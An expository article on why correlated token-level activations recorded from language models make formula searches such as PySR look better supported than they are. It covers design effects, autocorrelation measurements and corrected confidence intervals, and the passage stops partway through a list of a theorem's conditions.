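# Correlated activation samples and overstated goodness of fit in formula search

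## What a formula search does with recorded activations

Formula search, better known as symbolic regression, is a family of methods for finding a mathematical expression that fits a set of data and is short enough for a person to read. The computer searches for the form of the equation as well as its constants, whereas in ordinary regression the analyst chooses the form. The method goes back to the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers used it to rediscover simple laws of physics from idealised measurements. More recently, some researchers have applied it to neural networks. They record numbers that a network computes internally while it processes text, then search for a formula that reproduces one of those numbers from others. A good formula would give people a readable substitute for part of an opaque computation.

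One pass over a modest collection of text yields hundreds of thousands of recorded samples for a formula search. These samples come from far fewer texts, and samples from the same text tend to resemble each other. The usual measures of fit treat every sample as independent, so they can make a formula look better supported than it is.

### From text to rows

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe the most common design in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The model first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block adds information to the vector, drawn only from vectors at the same position and earlier positions in the text. A feed-forward block then adds information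 computed from the vector at that position alone, using a simple non-linear function. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is a number or vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position. To record activations, researchers attach a hook to a layer. A hook is a small piece of code that saves a copy of whatever passes through the layer. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026), a software package for running formula searches on neural networks, uses hooks to save both the inputs and the outputs of the component under study.

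*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) describes a typical way to collect activations, although it uses them for a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a small number of learned directions, rather than for a formula search. Mendoza-Smith cut or padded text from a public collection into sequences of 128 tokens, ran them through the small language model Pythia-70M, and saved the 512-number vector at layer 3 for every position. This produced 210,000 vectors, of which 200,000 were used for training and 5,000 for testing. Because each sequence yields 128 vectors, the full set comes from only about 1,640 sequences.

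The result is a table in which each row holds the activations at one token. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, describes the flattening step that produces this table. The raw recording has three dimensions (text, position in the text, and component of the vector). Flattening merges the first two, so each valid token position becomes one training example. The table no longer shows which text a row came from unless the researcher keeps the row order or adds a column identifying the text.

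Many pipelines also shuffle the rows. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a buffer of one million tokens that mixes rows from different documents, because training is unstable when batches aren't mixed this way. Shuffling moves related rows apart in the table but doesn't make them less related.

### One search, step by step

The most convenient program to follow is PySR, which SymTorch uses for its search and which *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes in detail. PySR stores each candidate formula as an expression tree. In the tree for x₀ × x₀ + cos(x₃), the plus sign is at the top. One branch below it holds the multiplication sign and its two copies of x₀, and the other holds the cosine and x₃. As PySR's *Features and Options* explains, each operator, constant and variable adds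 1 to a formula's complexity by default, though the user can make some of them count for more. This tree has six nodes, so the formula's default complexity is 6.

PySR searches for formulas by imitating natural selection. It begins with several separate populations of small random expressions. Within each population it runs tournaments, in which it draws a handful of expressions at random, compares their errors on the data, and usually picks the best. The comparison penalizes expressions whose size is already common in the population, which keeps the search working on short and long formulas at the same time. PySR then copies the winner and changes the copy.

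Most changes are mutations, such as turning a plus sign into a multiplication sign, inserting a node, deleting a branch or slightly adjusting a constant. Less often, PySR uses crossover, in which two winners swap branches. The new expression replaces the oldest member of the population, however well that member fits. Cranmer reports that this rule helps stop a population from settling too early on one kind of formula.

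After many rounds of this, PySR simplifies the expressions algebraically and fits their constants with BFGS, a standard numerical optimiser that adjusts them to reduce the error. PySR simplifies only occasionally, and Cranmer illustrates why with x × x − x × x. Simplifying this expression immediately would reduce it to zero, but one more mutation could turn it into x × x − x × y, which may be useful.

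Throughout the search, PySR keeps the most accurate expression it has found at each complexity. These expressions make up the Pareto front. *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data*, the front page of PySR's documentation, includes a small example with 100 rows, five random inputs and the noiseless target 2.5382 cos(x₃) + x₀² − 0.5. The table below shows the Pareto front from that search, with rounded constants and R² values calculated from the losses.

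| Complexity | Formula | Loss (mean squared error) | R² | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.432 | 42.354 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | x₀ × x₀ | 3.437 | 0.919 | 1.256 |
| 5 | x₀ × x₀ − 0.281 | 3.358 | 0.921 | 0.012 |
| 6 | x₀ × x₀ + cos(x₃) | 1.368 | 0.968 | 0.898 |
| 8 | x₀ × x₀ + 2.457 × cos(x₃) | 0.246 | 0.994 | 0.857 |
| 10 | (cos(x₃) − 0.197) × 2.538 + x₀ × x₀ | 0.000 | 1 | infinite |

The last formula is the right one, since 0.197 times 2.538 is 0.5. Real searches seldom give such a clear result. The front lists only the best formulas the search found, and a search that relies on random changes can miss better ones. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, compared PySR and four other programs with one that tries every formula up to a size limit, using 100,000 noise-free points from a bell curve. The exhaustive program found the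 bell curve at complexity 7. One of the other five programs found a longer version of it, and the other four, including PySR, returned only approximations.

Somebody still has to choose one formula from the front. PySR's score measures how much accuracy each step up in complexity buys. If one entry on the front has loss L₁ and complexity C₁, and the next has L₂ and C₂, then the second entry's score is

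score = (ln L₁ − ln L₂) / (C₂ − C₁),

the fall in log loss per unit of added complexity. Going from complexity 3 to 5 in the table, the loss barely moves, from 3.437 to 3.358. The log falls by 0.023, and dividing by the two added nodes gives 0.012. Under the default rule, which PySR's *API Reference* sets out, PySR discards every formula whose loss exceeds 1.5 times the lowest loss on the front and takes the highest score among those that remain. In the worked case the lowest loss is zero, so only the last formula survives.

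The score does not depend on the number of rows. The default loss is the sum of squared errors divided by the row count, so filling the table with 200 copies of the same data would leave every formula's loss and score unchanged. An extra node that cuts the loss by 1% scores 0.01 whether the table has 100 rows or 20,000. (The row count does affect how the search runs. Above 1,000 rows, PySR saves time by comparing candidates on small random batches, though it still uses the full dataset to decide which formulas enter the front.) The score therefore does not indicate whether a small gain would also appear in new data. Desmond calls it a heuristic, and compares using it to making up a trade-off between fit and parameters without knowing the statistical theory that provides one.

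### R² and the held-out test

R² is the share of the target's variance that a formula explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the recorded value in a row, ŷ is the formula's prediction for that row and ȳ is the mean of the target. A formula that always predicts the mean has an R² of 0, and a perfect formula has an R² of 1.

On the training rows, which are the rows used in the search, R² always rises with formula length along the Pareto front, because a longer formula enters the front only if it fits better than every shorter one. Desmond gives the extreme case of a polynomial of degree N − 1, which can pass exactly through any N points with distinct input values, even if they are pure noise. A high training R² may mean that the search found a real pattern, or only that the formula had enough nodes to fit the rows without one.

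Researchers therefore hold some rows back. They run the search on the training rows, freeze the chosen formula and its constants, and compute R² on the held-out rows. This R² can be negative, because a frozen formula can predict worse than the mean does. Tan and colleagues report an example from a comparison method that fits straight-line approximations to a model of Californian house prices. One approximation had a weighted R² of −74 on held-out points.

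Any dataset contains some patterns that will recur in new data and some accidental ones that won't, and a longer formula can fit more of both. The terms that fit accidental patterns don't help on new rows, and they usually make the formula somewhat less accurate there. Desmond notes that one common way to choose a formula from the front is to look for the complexity at which accuracy becomes significantly worse on the test rows than on the training rows.

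Even a sound held-out test measures only prediction on rows of the same kind. *MOSAIC-SR* (2026), which introduces another formula-search program, points out that an expression with a high test R² can still have the wrong variables, constants or form. Over a narrow range, a polynomial can match an exponential law almost perfectly. When the target is a vector, R² can also be high despite large errors outside a few dominant directions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found autoencoders that explained 99.96% of the total variance in one model's activations but left 33% of the variance outside the largest direction unexplained. This second problem does not arise when the target is a single number.

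### What it means for rows to be independent

Two rows are independent if knowing one does not help predict the other, beyond what is already known about rows in general, as with two tosses of a coin. Thermometer readings from a single afternoon are not independent, so 200 of them would count as something much closer to one observation than to 200 in an estimate of a city's yearly average temperature.

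Confidence intervals depend on independence because independent errors, some too high and others too low, partly cancel when averaged. If N rows have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the average of all N has a standard error of σ/√N. An error that many rows share does not cancel, however many rows there are.

The penalties that statisticians use to compare simple models with complex ones also depend on the rows being independent. Cranmer notes that minimising the mean squared error amounts to maximising a likelihood in which every data point follows a bell curve of the same width. The likelihood of a whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its rows only if the rows' errors are independent. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where lower is better, builds on this likelihood. For bell-curve errors it equals N ln(loss) + p ln N, apart from a constant, where N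 is the number of rows and p is the number of fitted constants. If a new term with one constant cuts the loss by 1%, then with 20,000 rows the first part falls by 201 and the penalty rises by 9.9, so the BIC strongly favours keeping the term. With 100 rows the first part falls by only 1.0 and the penalty rises by 4.6, so the BIC favours dropping it. Whether the 1% improvement justifies the term therefore depends on how many rows should count as independent.

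A random split assigns each row to training or test data separately by chance. Testing on the held-out rows shows how well a formula fits new data only if the rows are independent, so that no training row carries information about the chance features of a test row. When the rows are tokens, a random split puts tokens from the same document in both sets.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher runs 100 documents of 200 tokens each through a language model and records one row per token, which gives 20,000 rows. The search looks for a formula that predicts one scalar activation, the target, from other activations at the same token. Target values from different documents are uncorrelated, while any two from the same document have a correlation of 0.1. With documents as the groups, 0.1 is the within-group correlation, written ρ. One can think of each target value as the overall mean plus an offset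 shared by all 200 tokens in the document plus a token-specific part. The offset contributes a tenth of the variance.

A correlation of 0.1 between tokens of the same document is easy to overlook. The target at one token explains only 1% of the variance in the target at another, and a scatter plot of such pairs would show no obvious pattern. But each document contains 19,900 such pairs, and their small correlations all have the same sign.

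If ρ were 0, each of the 20,000 rows would be a separate observation. If ρ were 1, all 200 tokens of a document would repeat a single value, leaving only 100 observations, one per document. The standard error of the target's mean would be about 14 times larger with ρ at 1 than with ρ at 0. With ρ at 0.1, is a formula that fits this table backed by 20,000 observations, by 100, or by some number between?

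## Measured dependence between activations

The answer depends on ρ, which the example assumed to be 0.1. In a real recording, ρ depends on how the researcher chose the text and how the network processes it. Neighbouring tokens share a topic and some grammar, overlapping context windows send the same text through the model several times, and prompts built from one template repeat the same wording.

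### Where the dependence comes from

The vector at position 100 draws on positions 1 to 100 and the vector at position 101 draws on positions 1 to 101, so nearly all of their inputs are the same. This produces correlation even in an untrained network. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured it in a small five-layer model before training, when its attention blocks spread their weight almost evenly over the preceding text. The correlation between activations at different positions was about 0.013 in layer 1 and 0.066 in layer 4, whatever the distance between them. The token embeddings, which the model computes before any attention, showed no such correlation. Training replaced most of this uniform correlation with correlation tied to the content of the text.

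In natural text, much of the long-range correlation comes from the document as a whole. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) studied individual features, the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder. They measured how much of the extra signal along a feature's direction remained a given number of tokens after the feature became active, both in real documents and in texts spliced together from sentences of different documents.

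The signal faded roughly as a power of the distance, with an exponent of about 0.32 in real documents and about 0.9 in the spliced texts. Those curves imply that the signal at a distance of 512 tokens is about 14% of its one-token value in a real document and less than 0.5% in a spliced one. Grammar within sentences is the same in both kinds of text, so it can't explain the difference.

Overlapping windows add to this. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so researchers have to cut long texts into windows. Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025), in *LITcoder*, describe three ways of doing so in their software library, which predicts brain activity from language-model activations:

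- Under the full-context policy, a window of fixed size slides along the text, and the library saves the vector at the final token of each word.
- Under the half-context policy, the start of the window moves forward by half a window at a time.
- Under the reset policy, the window starts afresh once it is full, so consecutive windows share no text.

If each window holds L tokens and starts s tokens after the previous one, each token not near the ends of the text appears in L/s windows, and adjacent windows share L − s tokens. The table gives these counts for 512-token windows, with each word counted as one token.

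| Policy | Step s | Windows containing each token | Text shared by adjacent windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 1 | 512 | 99.8% |
| Half context | 256 | 2 | 50% |
| Reset context | 512 | 1 | 0% |

If a researcher saves every position in every half-context window, each token gets two rows, which differ only because one has more preceding text. Resetting the window avoids these near-copies, but the 512 tokens inside one window still share much of their preceding text, and consecutive windows may come from the same document. Of the four brain-scan studies that Binhuraib and colleagues compared, three used full context and one used half context.

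Prompts built from the same template can produce duplicate activation vectors. In a model with causal masking, where no position can use information from later ones, two prompts with the same first 30 tokens have the same vectors at those 30 positions in every layer, apart from rounding. If 1,000 prompts share a 30-token opening, it fills 30,000 rows of the table, but only 30 of them are distinct. The later rows differ from prompt to prompt but still come from prompts that share the template's wording.

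Cagnetta and Acevedo ran about 33.6 million sentences through a model trained on an artificial language with 32 symbols. This is an extreme case, because the activations at the first position can take only 32 distinct values, and those at the second only 256. Ordinary text has a milder version of this problem because many models put the same marker at the start of every sequence. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of open sparse autoencoders, leaves those markers out of its training data.

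Row counts can overstate the number of independent samples even when no prompt is copied. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026) examines a synthetic task in which each sequence repeats a single symbol 64 times. A dataset of 41 million token positions has about 313 positions for each of its 131,072 symbols, but only about 4.9 independently drawn sequences per symbol.

Activations can still be correlated after exact copies are removed. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, separated the number of distinct activations from the total number of presentations to an autoencoder. With the total at 128 million, raising the number of distinct activations from 1 million to 128 million increased the variance explained by their smallest autoencoder from 58.0% to 63.9%. They point out that activations in context are correlated, so distinct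 activations are not necessarily independent.

### Why a deterministic network leaves correlated residuals

A trained network normally computes the same activations every time it processes the same text, apart from rounding. A formula's errors therefore come from what it leaves out, not from measurement noise in the usual sense. The target may depend on thousands of numbers computed from the text so far, while a short formula uses only a few of them. The influence of the others ends up in the residual, which is the recorded value minus the formula's prediction.

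Suppose the target equals 2x + 0.5z, where x varies independently from token to token, and z is 1 in documents of computer code and 0 in all others. If z isn't an available input, the best formula the search can find is 2x plus a constant. With equal numbers of code and other documents, the residual is +0.25 at every token in code documents and −0.25 in the others. These residuals look like coin tosses in a shuffled table, but they don't cancel within a document because they are all the same there.

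Real omitted variables usually persist less completely than this. The artificial language provides a check because its hidden variables are known. Each 32-token sentence starts as a single symbol, which splits into two by one of eight rules, and the splitting repeats until there are 32 symbols. Cagnetta and Acevedo regressed the trained model's activations on all 63 symbols in this tree, including the tokens themselves, and placed no restriction on the separate effect of each symbol. The residual therefore contained only what a sum of separate effects could not reproduce, such as interactions between symbols.

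These residuals were still correlated. In layers 3 and 4, they accounted for 30% to 44% of the correlation between activations one to three tokens apart, and 4% to 9% between those four to seven tokens apart. A formula with all the right variables can thus still leave correlated errors if it combines them in the wrong way.

Luo and colleagues tested whether features active earlier in a natural text document could correct an autoencoder's errors later on. They fitted the correction on 200 documents and tested it on 100 others. In the small model Pythia-160M, features from one token earlier removed 0.89% of the squared error for one type of autoencoder and 0.61% for another. Features from 32 tokens earlier still removed 0.22% and 0.13%. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, the reduction was about 0.40% at one token and fell to about 0.02% by 16 tokens. Features from unrelated text did not help.

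These shares are small but can still matter here. For a single number, explaining 0.89% of the variance requires a correlation of about 0.09, close to the 0.1 in the example of 100 documents. The test probably understates the dependence, because the correction used only one weight per feature and one earlier position. However, the test relates errors to earlier features rather than to earlier errors, so it doesn't measure the autocorrelation of the errors.

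### Autocorrelation in five language models

The broadest measurements of dependence between activations also come from Cagnetta and Acevedo. At each token position they subtracted the average activation vector over all texts, then rescaled the vectors so that their average squared length was 1. They defined the autocorrelation of layer ℓ at a lag of τ tokens as

c_ℓ(τ) = E[φ_{T−τ} · φ_T],

where φ_T is the rescaled activation at the last token of a text, φ_{T−τ} is the one τ tokens earlier, and E is the average over texts. The dot product multiplies the two vectors component by component and adds up the results. The autocorrelation is 1 at lag zero, and it is 0 at lags where the activations are unrelated. Its sum over lags, the integrated autocorrelation,

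χ_ℓ = Σ_τ c_ℓ(τ),

is large when the correlations are strong or last for a long time.

They computed both quantities for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Pythia-160M, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The texts came from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and The Pile, a mixture of web pages, books, code and academic papers. Each curve used 500 texts cut to the same length. They clipped each text's activations at the 5th and 95th percentiles to stop a few huge values from dominating. They found the same pattern when they repeated the measurement on Gemma 2 9B without clipping.

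Autocorrelation grew with depth in all five models, though more consistently in the Gemma and Llama models than in Pythia-160M. In the shallowest layers the correlation faded within a few tokens, while in the deepest it levelled off above zero for the rest of the text.

The artificial language suggests why depth matters. Symbols higher up the tree govern longer stretches of a sentence, and they appear in later layers of the model. The autocorrelation in layer 4 fell in steps at the distances where those stretches ended, by a factor of 7 between lags 3 and 4 and by a factor of 13 between lags 7 and 8. Natural text has no known tree, so this explanation is harder to test there.

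A level tail could mean that the correlation decays very slowly, or that every token in a text shares a constant offset. Cagnetta and Acevedo separated these possibilities by shuffling the token positions within each text, using Gemma 2 2B and The Pile. Shuffling destroys the order of the activations but leaves their average unchanged. If a text has T activations with mean m, and δ_t is the deviation of activation t from that mean, then the average dot product between two different positions is

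‖m‖² − (1/(T − 1)) × (1/T) Σ‖δ_t‖².

The second term was below 0.01 in this experiment, so after shuffling, the autocorrelation should be almost the same at every lag. Its value is the share of variance that belongs to the text as a whole. If each text is treated as a group, this share is the within-group correlation ρ, averaged over all directions of the activation vector.

The shuffled curves were flat, at a level that rose with depth. When Cagnetta and Acevedo instead subtracted each text's own mean from its activations, the tail disappeared. The remaining correlation was local, and across the five models its sum over lags grew through roughly the first half of the layers and then stopped growing. The extra long-range correlation in the deepest layers is therefore mostly an offset shared by all tokens in a text. Keeping only every tenth token weakens the local correlation but does not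 remove this offset.

Shuffling the positions also showed that features stay active from one token to the next. Among the 1,000 most active features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B, the average run of consecutive active tokens grew from 1.1 in the first layer to 1.8 deeper in the network. With the positions shuffled, it stayed between 1.1 and 1.3. Across the layers of each model, average run length correlated with integrated autocorrelation at 0.59 to 0.92. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because both quantities rise with depth and the layers of one network are not independent observations.

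An intervention gives more direct evidence that persistent features account for the autocorrelation. Cagnetta and Acevedo took 500 long runs of persistent features in a deep layer of each model. For each run, they removed the feature's direction from every activation except the last, then measured how much the average correlation with the last activation changed. The table gives the results for The Pile.

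| Model | One persistent feature removed | Three persistent features removed | All active features removed | One non-persistent feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −3.9% | −7.5% | −58.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −3.2% | −6.2% | −53.0% | 0.0% |
| Pythia-160M | −12.2% | −18.0% | −43.7% | −0.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | −4.4% | −5.6% | −68.1% | −0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | −6.8% | −20.3% | −65.8% | −0.2% |

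The results on WikiText were similar. Size may explain part of the difference between persistent and non-persistent features, because persistent features also tend to be larger. In Gemma 2 9B on WikiText, removing a persistent feature reduced an activation's squared length by a median of 1.2%, compared with 0.29% for a non-persistent one. The table also shows that no single feature accounts for most of the dependence, so a researcher can't remove it by deleting one topic direction. Some correlation remains even when every active feature is removed, partly because the autoencoders reconstruct the activations imperfectly.

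### Dependence that changes along the text

All of those natural-text curves were measured backwards from the last token. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, tested whether position matters, using Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on text from The Pile. At evenly spaced positions, they computed the cosine similarity (the dot product after rescaling both vectors to length 1) between the activation there and the activations 5 to 20 tokens earlier. For comparison, they built an artificial version in which the similarity depended only on the lag. The real similarities varied noticeably with position, so a single curve of correlation against lag cannot describe a whole document.

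The activations also spread into more directions as the text went on. Lubana and colleagues compared activations from different texts at the same position and took the inverse of their average squared cosine similarity. This number equals k when the activations are spread evenly over k perpendicular directions. It rose steadily with position in both models, but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each text. Rows from the 10th and 500th tokens of a document therefore come from different distributions, and two unrelated quantities that both drift with position can look related.

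They projected each activation onto the space spanned by the activations before it, and found that the preceding 500 tokens captured up to 80% of its variance. Part of that figure comes simply from using so many directions. Each Gemma-2-2B activation has 2,304 components, so 500 random directions would capture about 22% of the variance of an unrelated vector with no preferred direction. Real activations do have preferred directions, so 500 tokens of unrelated text would probably capture more than that. The projection weights are also fitted to the activation itself, so the result doesn't show how well earlier activations could predict it.

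Lubana and colleagues also trained a module to rebuild each Gemma-2-2B activation from a weighted mixture of earlier ones. The module explained 40% of the variance on web text, 33% on code and 29% on simple stories. Like the projection, it uses the current activation to set its weights, but it has much less freedom. The dependence is still substantial on this measure, but much weaker than the 80% figure suggests.

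### Measuring the dependence of one formula

A formula search can't use any of these whole-vector figures directly, because the dot product averages over all directions of the activation vector and gives more weight to directions with more variance. An average correlation of 0.1 could mean that every direction has a correlation of 0.1, or that a tenth of the variance is constant within each document and the rest is unrelated from token to token. In the second case, a target in the constant part would supply one useful value per document, while a target in the rest would supply a new one at every token. Luo and colleagues note that two texts can have the same overall correlation even when different features produce it.

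A search requires measurements of dependence in its own target, inputs and residuals, because dependence can differ a lot among them. If an input shares the target's document-wide offset, only a formula that uses this input can remove the offset from the residuals. Dependence in the inputs also matters, because the precision of a fitted constant depends on how the residual and the input that the constant multiplies vary together within documents.

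To measure dependence between activations, the researcher has to label every row with its document, position and prompt template before shuffling. The researcher can also use the labels to find exact copies by comparing the tokens the model had processed up to each row. Comparing the activations themselves is less reliable, since rounding can make copies differ slightly.

The next step is to run the search on some documents and compute the residuals on others. Residuals from the training documents can make the dependence look too small, because the search may already have fitted those documents' offsets. After subtracting the overall mean residual, the autocorrelation at lag k is

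r_k = (average of e_t × e_{t+k}) / (average of e_t²),

where e_t is the residual at position t and the upper average runs over pairs of rows from the same document. Subtracting each document's own mean instead would remove the shared offset. Computing r_k both ways shows how much of the dependence is local and how much belongs to the whole document. Given what Lubana and colleagues found, it is also worth computing r_k separately for early and late positions.

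The within-group correlation comes from comparing documents with each other. With m rows in each document, let A be m times the variance of the document means, and let B be the average variance within documents. Then

ρ = (A − B) / (A + (m − 1)B).

In the example of 100 documents with 200 tokens each, suppose the target has a total variance of 1. If the tokens were independent, the document means would have a variance of 0.005, so A and B would both be 1 and ρ would be 0. With the assumed correlation, the means have a variance of 0.1045, which makes A 20.9 and B 0.9, and the formula gives a ρ of 0.1. The same calculation works for the inputs and the residuals, and with templates, conversations or websites as the groups. The researcher should try the broadest grouping that could plausibly matter, since two documents from one website may be related.

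The precision of this estimate depends mainly on the number of documents. In the example, if the values are normally distributed, the standard error of ρ is about 0.013 with 100 documents and about 0.045 with ten, even though ten documents supply 2,000 rows. The researcher has to repeat the calculation for each formula on the Pareto front, because every added term changes the residuals. Each formula's ρ is then used to calculate its design effect, the factor by which dependence multiplies the variance of an estimate. A formula that captures a document's topic can have a much smaller design effect than one that ignores it.

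## How dependence shrinks the effective sample and narrows intervals

The design effect follows from the variance of an average. Suppose a table has G groups of m rows each, N rows in all, and every value has variance σ². Two values from the same group have correlation ρ, and values from different groups are uncorrelated. The variance of a sum equals the variances of its terms plus the covariances of all pairs, counting each pair twice. One group therefore contributes m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², which add up to mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Adding the G groups and dividing by N² gives

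variance of the mean = (σ²/N) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the rows were independent, the variance would be σ²/N. The bracketed factor is the design effect, and dividing N by it gives the effective sample size.

In the example of 100 documents with 200 tokens each and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9. The 20,000 rows determine the target's mean about as precisely as 957 independent rows would. A standard error that treats all rows as independent is too small by a factor of √20.9, or about 4.6.

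Recording more tokens from the same documents barely raises the effective sample size, which approaches G/ρ, or 1,000 here, as m grows. Recording ten times as many tokens per document would give 200,000 rows but an effective sample size of only 996. Taking 20 tokens from each of 1,000 documents would keep the total at 20,000 rows but raise the effective sample size to 6,897.

Real documents also differ in length, and long ones contribute a disproportionate number of correlated pairs. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the usual correction, which replaces m − 1 with m̄ − 1 + V/m̄, where m̄ is the mean group size and V is the variance of the group sizes. If document lengths had a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 200, the design effect would rise from 20.9 to 40.9, and the effective sample size would fall to 489.

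### Correlation that fades with distance

This derivation gives every pair of tokens in a document the same correlation. If the correlation depends on distance instead, a sequence of n rows has n − k pairs at lag k, and the same sum gives a design effect of

1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) r_k,

where r_k is the autocorrelation at lag k and the sum runs over all lags from 1 to n − 1. In the simplest model, the first-order autoregressive process or AR(1), each value is ρ times the previous value plus fresh noise. Here ρ is the lag-one autocorrelation, and r_k equals ρ to the power k. For a long sequence the design effect is then 1 + 2ρ/(1 − ρ), which simplifies to (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). The effective sample size is

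n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

A lag-one autocorrelation of 0.5 cuts the sample to a third, and one of 0.8 cuts it to a ninth.

Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, simulated the effect of dependence on prediction error. They generated AR(1) data with lag-one autocorrelations (ρ) of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and plotted how far a fitted model's error exceeded the lowest achievable error as the number of rows (n) grew. At any row count, stronger dependence meant a larger error, though all three curves fell at a similar rate. When they plotted the errors against n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) instead, the three curves collapsed onto one. By this measure, 9,000 rows with an autocorrelation of 0.8 are equivalent to 1,500 rows with an autocorrelation of 0.2.

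Bi and Calhoun warn that their theory may not cover strong long-range correlation, such as the flat autocorrelation tail that Cagnetta and Acevedo found in deep layers. Suppose the autocorrelation at lag k is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ᵏ, a constant offset across the document plus a local part that halves with each token. The lag-one value is 0.55, so the AR(1) formula gives the 20,000 rows an effective size of about 5,800. Summing over all lags gives a design effect of 22.7 and an effective size of 882. Nearly all of the design effect comes from the small offset, which a lag-one measurement can't separate from the local correlation.

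Keeping only every tenth token would leave 2,000 rows, equivalent to about 690 independent ones, so discarding 90% of the table would reduce its effective sample size by only 22%.

### The precision of a fitted constant

A formula search produces constants, such as slopes, offsets and exponents, and these usually have a different design effect from the mean. Take the simplest case, y = βx + e, where x is an input measured from its own mean and e is the residual. The least-squares estimate of β misses the true value by

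Σ x_i e_i / Σ x_i².

The numerator adds up products of input and residual. If the input and the residual vary independently of each other, the products at two tokens of the same document have correlation ρ_x ρ_e, where ρ_x is the within-group correlation of the input and ρ_e that of the residual. Repeating the earlier derivation with these products gives a design effect of

1 + (m − 1) ρ_x ρ_e.

Economists call this the Moulton factor, after Brent Moulton. Cameron and Miller say it is exact when all groups are the same size and every input is constant within groups, and a useful approximation otherwise.

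The two correlations multiply because a shared error can bias the slope only if the input tends to stay on one side of its mean throughout the document. Suppose every residual in one document is 0.25 too high. If the input swings above and below its mean from token to token, the error pushes the slope up at some tokens and down at others, and these effects mostly cancel. If the input stays above its mean for the whole document, all 200 tokens push the slope in the same direction.

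The table applies the formula to the running example, with ρ_e at 0.1.

| ρ_x | Design effect | Effective sample size | True standard error ÷ naive one | Actual coverage of a naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20,000 | 1.0 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 2.99 | 6,689 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 10.95 | 1,826 | 3.3 | 45% |
| 1 | 20.9 | 957 | 4.6 | 33% |

With ρ_x at 0.5, the naive interval extends 1.96 naive standard errors on each side of the estimate, which is only 0.59 true standard errors. It therefore misses the true slope about 55% of the time, and a useless input would appear significant at the 5% level equally often. But applying the target's own design effect of 20.9 to every constant would be too pessimistic, since an input with a ρ_x of 0.1 has a design effect of only about 3.

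Weak correlations have caused large errors in practice. Cameron and Miller describe Moulton's regression predicting the earnings of 18,946 American workers in 49 states, an average of 387 workers per state. The residuals had a within-state correlation of only 0.032, but with groups that large, the design effect was about 13.3 for an input that took one value per state. The correct standard errors were 3.7 times the naive ones.

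The product can also be negative. *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) reports a simulation with 40 groups of 10 rows and a residual correlation of 0.771. The design effect was 7.94 for an input that was constant within groups and 0.23 for an input with its group means removed. Values that sum to zero within a group of 10 have an average pairwise correlation of −1/9, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × (−1/9) × 0.771 = 0.23. For that input, the naive standard error was about twice as large as it should have been.

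Suppose the search returns y = a·xᵇ + c. A small change in the exponent b changes the prediction by a·xᵇ·ln x per unit of b, so near the best fit this quantity replaces x in the method used for the slope. Before computing ρ_x, the researcher also has to remove the part of this quantity that changes in a and c could reproduce. Each constant in a formula can therefore have its own effective sample size. The offset c behaves much like a mean, so its effective sample size may be close to 957.

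Suppose b is estimated at 1.90 with a naive standard error of 0.03. The naive interval runs from 1.84 to 1.96 and appears to rule out a square law. If the design effect for b is 10.95, the corrected standard error is 0.099, and the interval from 1.71 to 2.09 includes 2.

### An objection from learning theory

Some theoretical work suggests that dependence need not shrink the effective sample this much. The traditional way to prove error bounds for dependent data is to cut a sequence into blocks of k rows, long enough to be nearly independent, and count each block as one observation. The bound then depends on n/k instead of n. With blocks as long as the documents, the running example would have only 100 observations.

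Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, prove that this loss is avoidable for squared error. For candidates with d adjustable constants, the leading term in the fitted candidate's excess error is, up to a constant factor,

V × [d + ln(1/δ)] / n,

where δ is the probability that the bound fails and V is a variance that measures noise. The divisor is n, with no reduction for the mixing time, which is roughly how long the dependence takes to fade. The mixing time affects only smaller terms and the minimum sample size. The theorem has four conditions:

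- The data are stationary, meaning that their distribution doesn't change along the sequence, and the dependence between past and future fades with distance.
- The set of candidate formulas is either convex (any weighted average of two candidates is also a candidate) or realizable (the best candidate equals the target's average value given the inputs).
- The typical size of the difference between a candidate and the best one limits how extreme that difference can get.
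- The sample is larger than a minimum called the burn-in.

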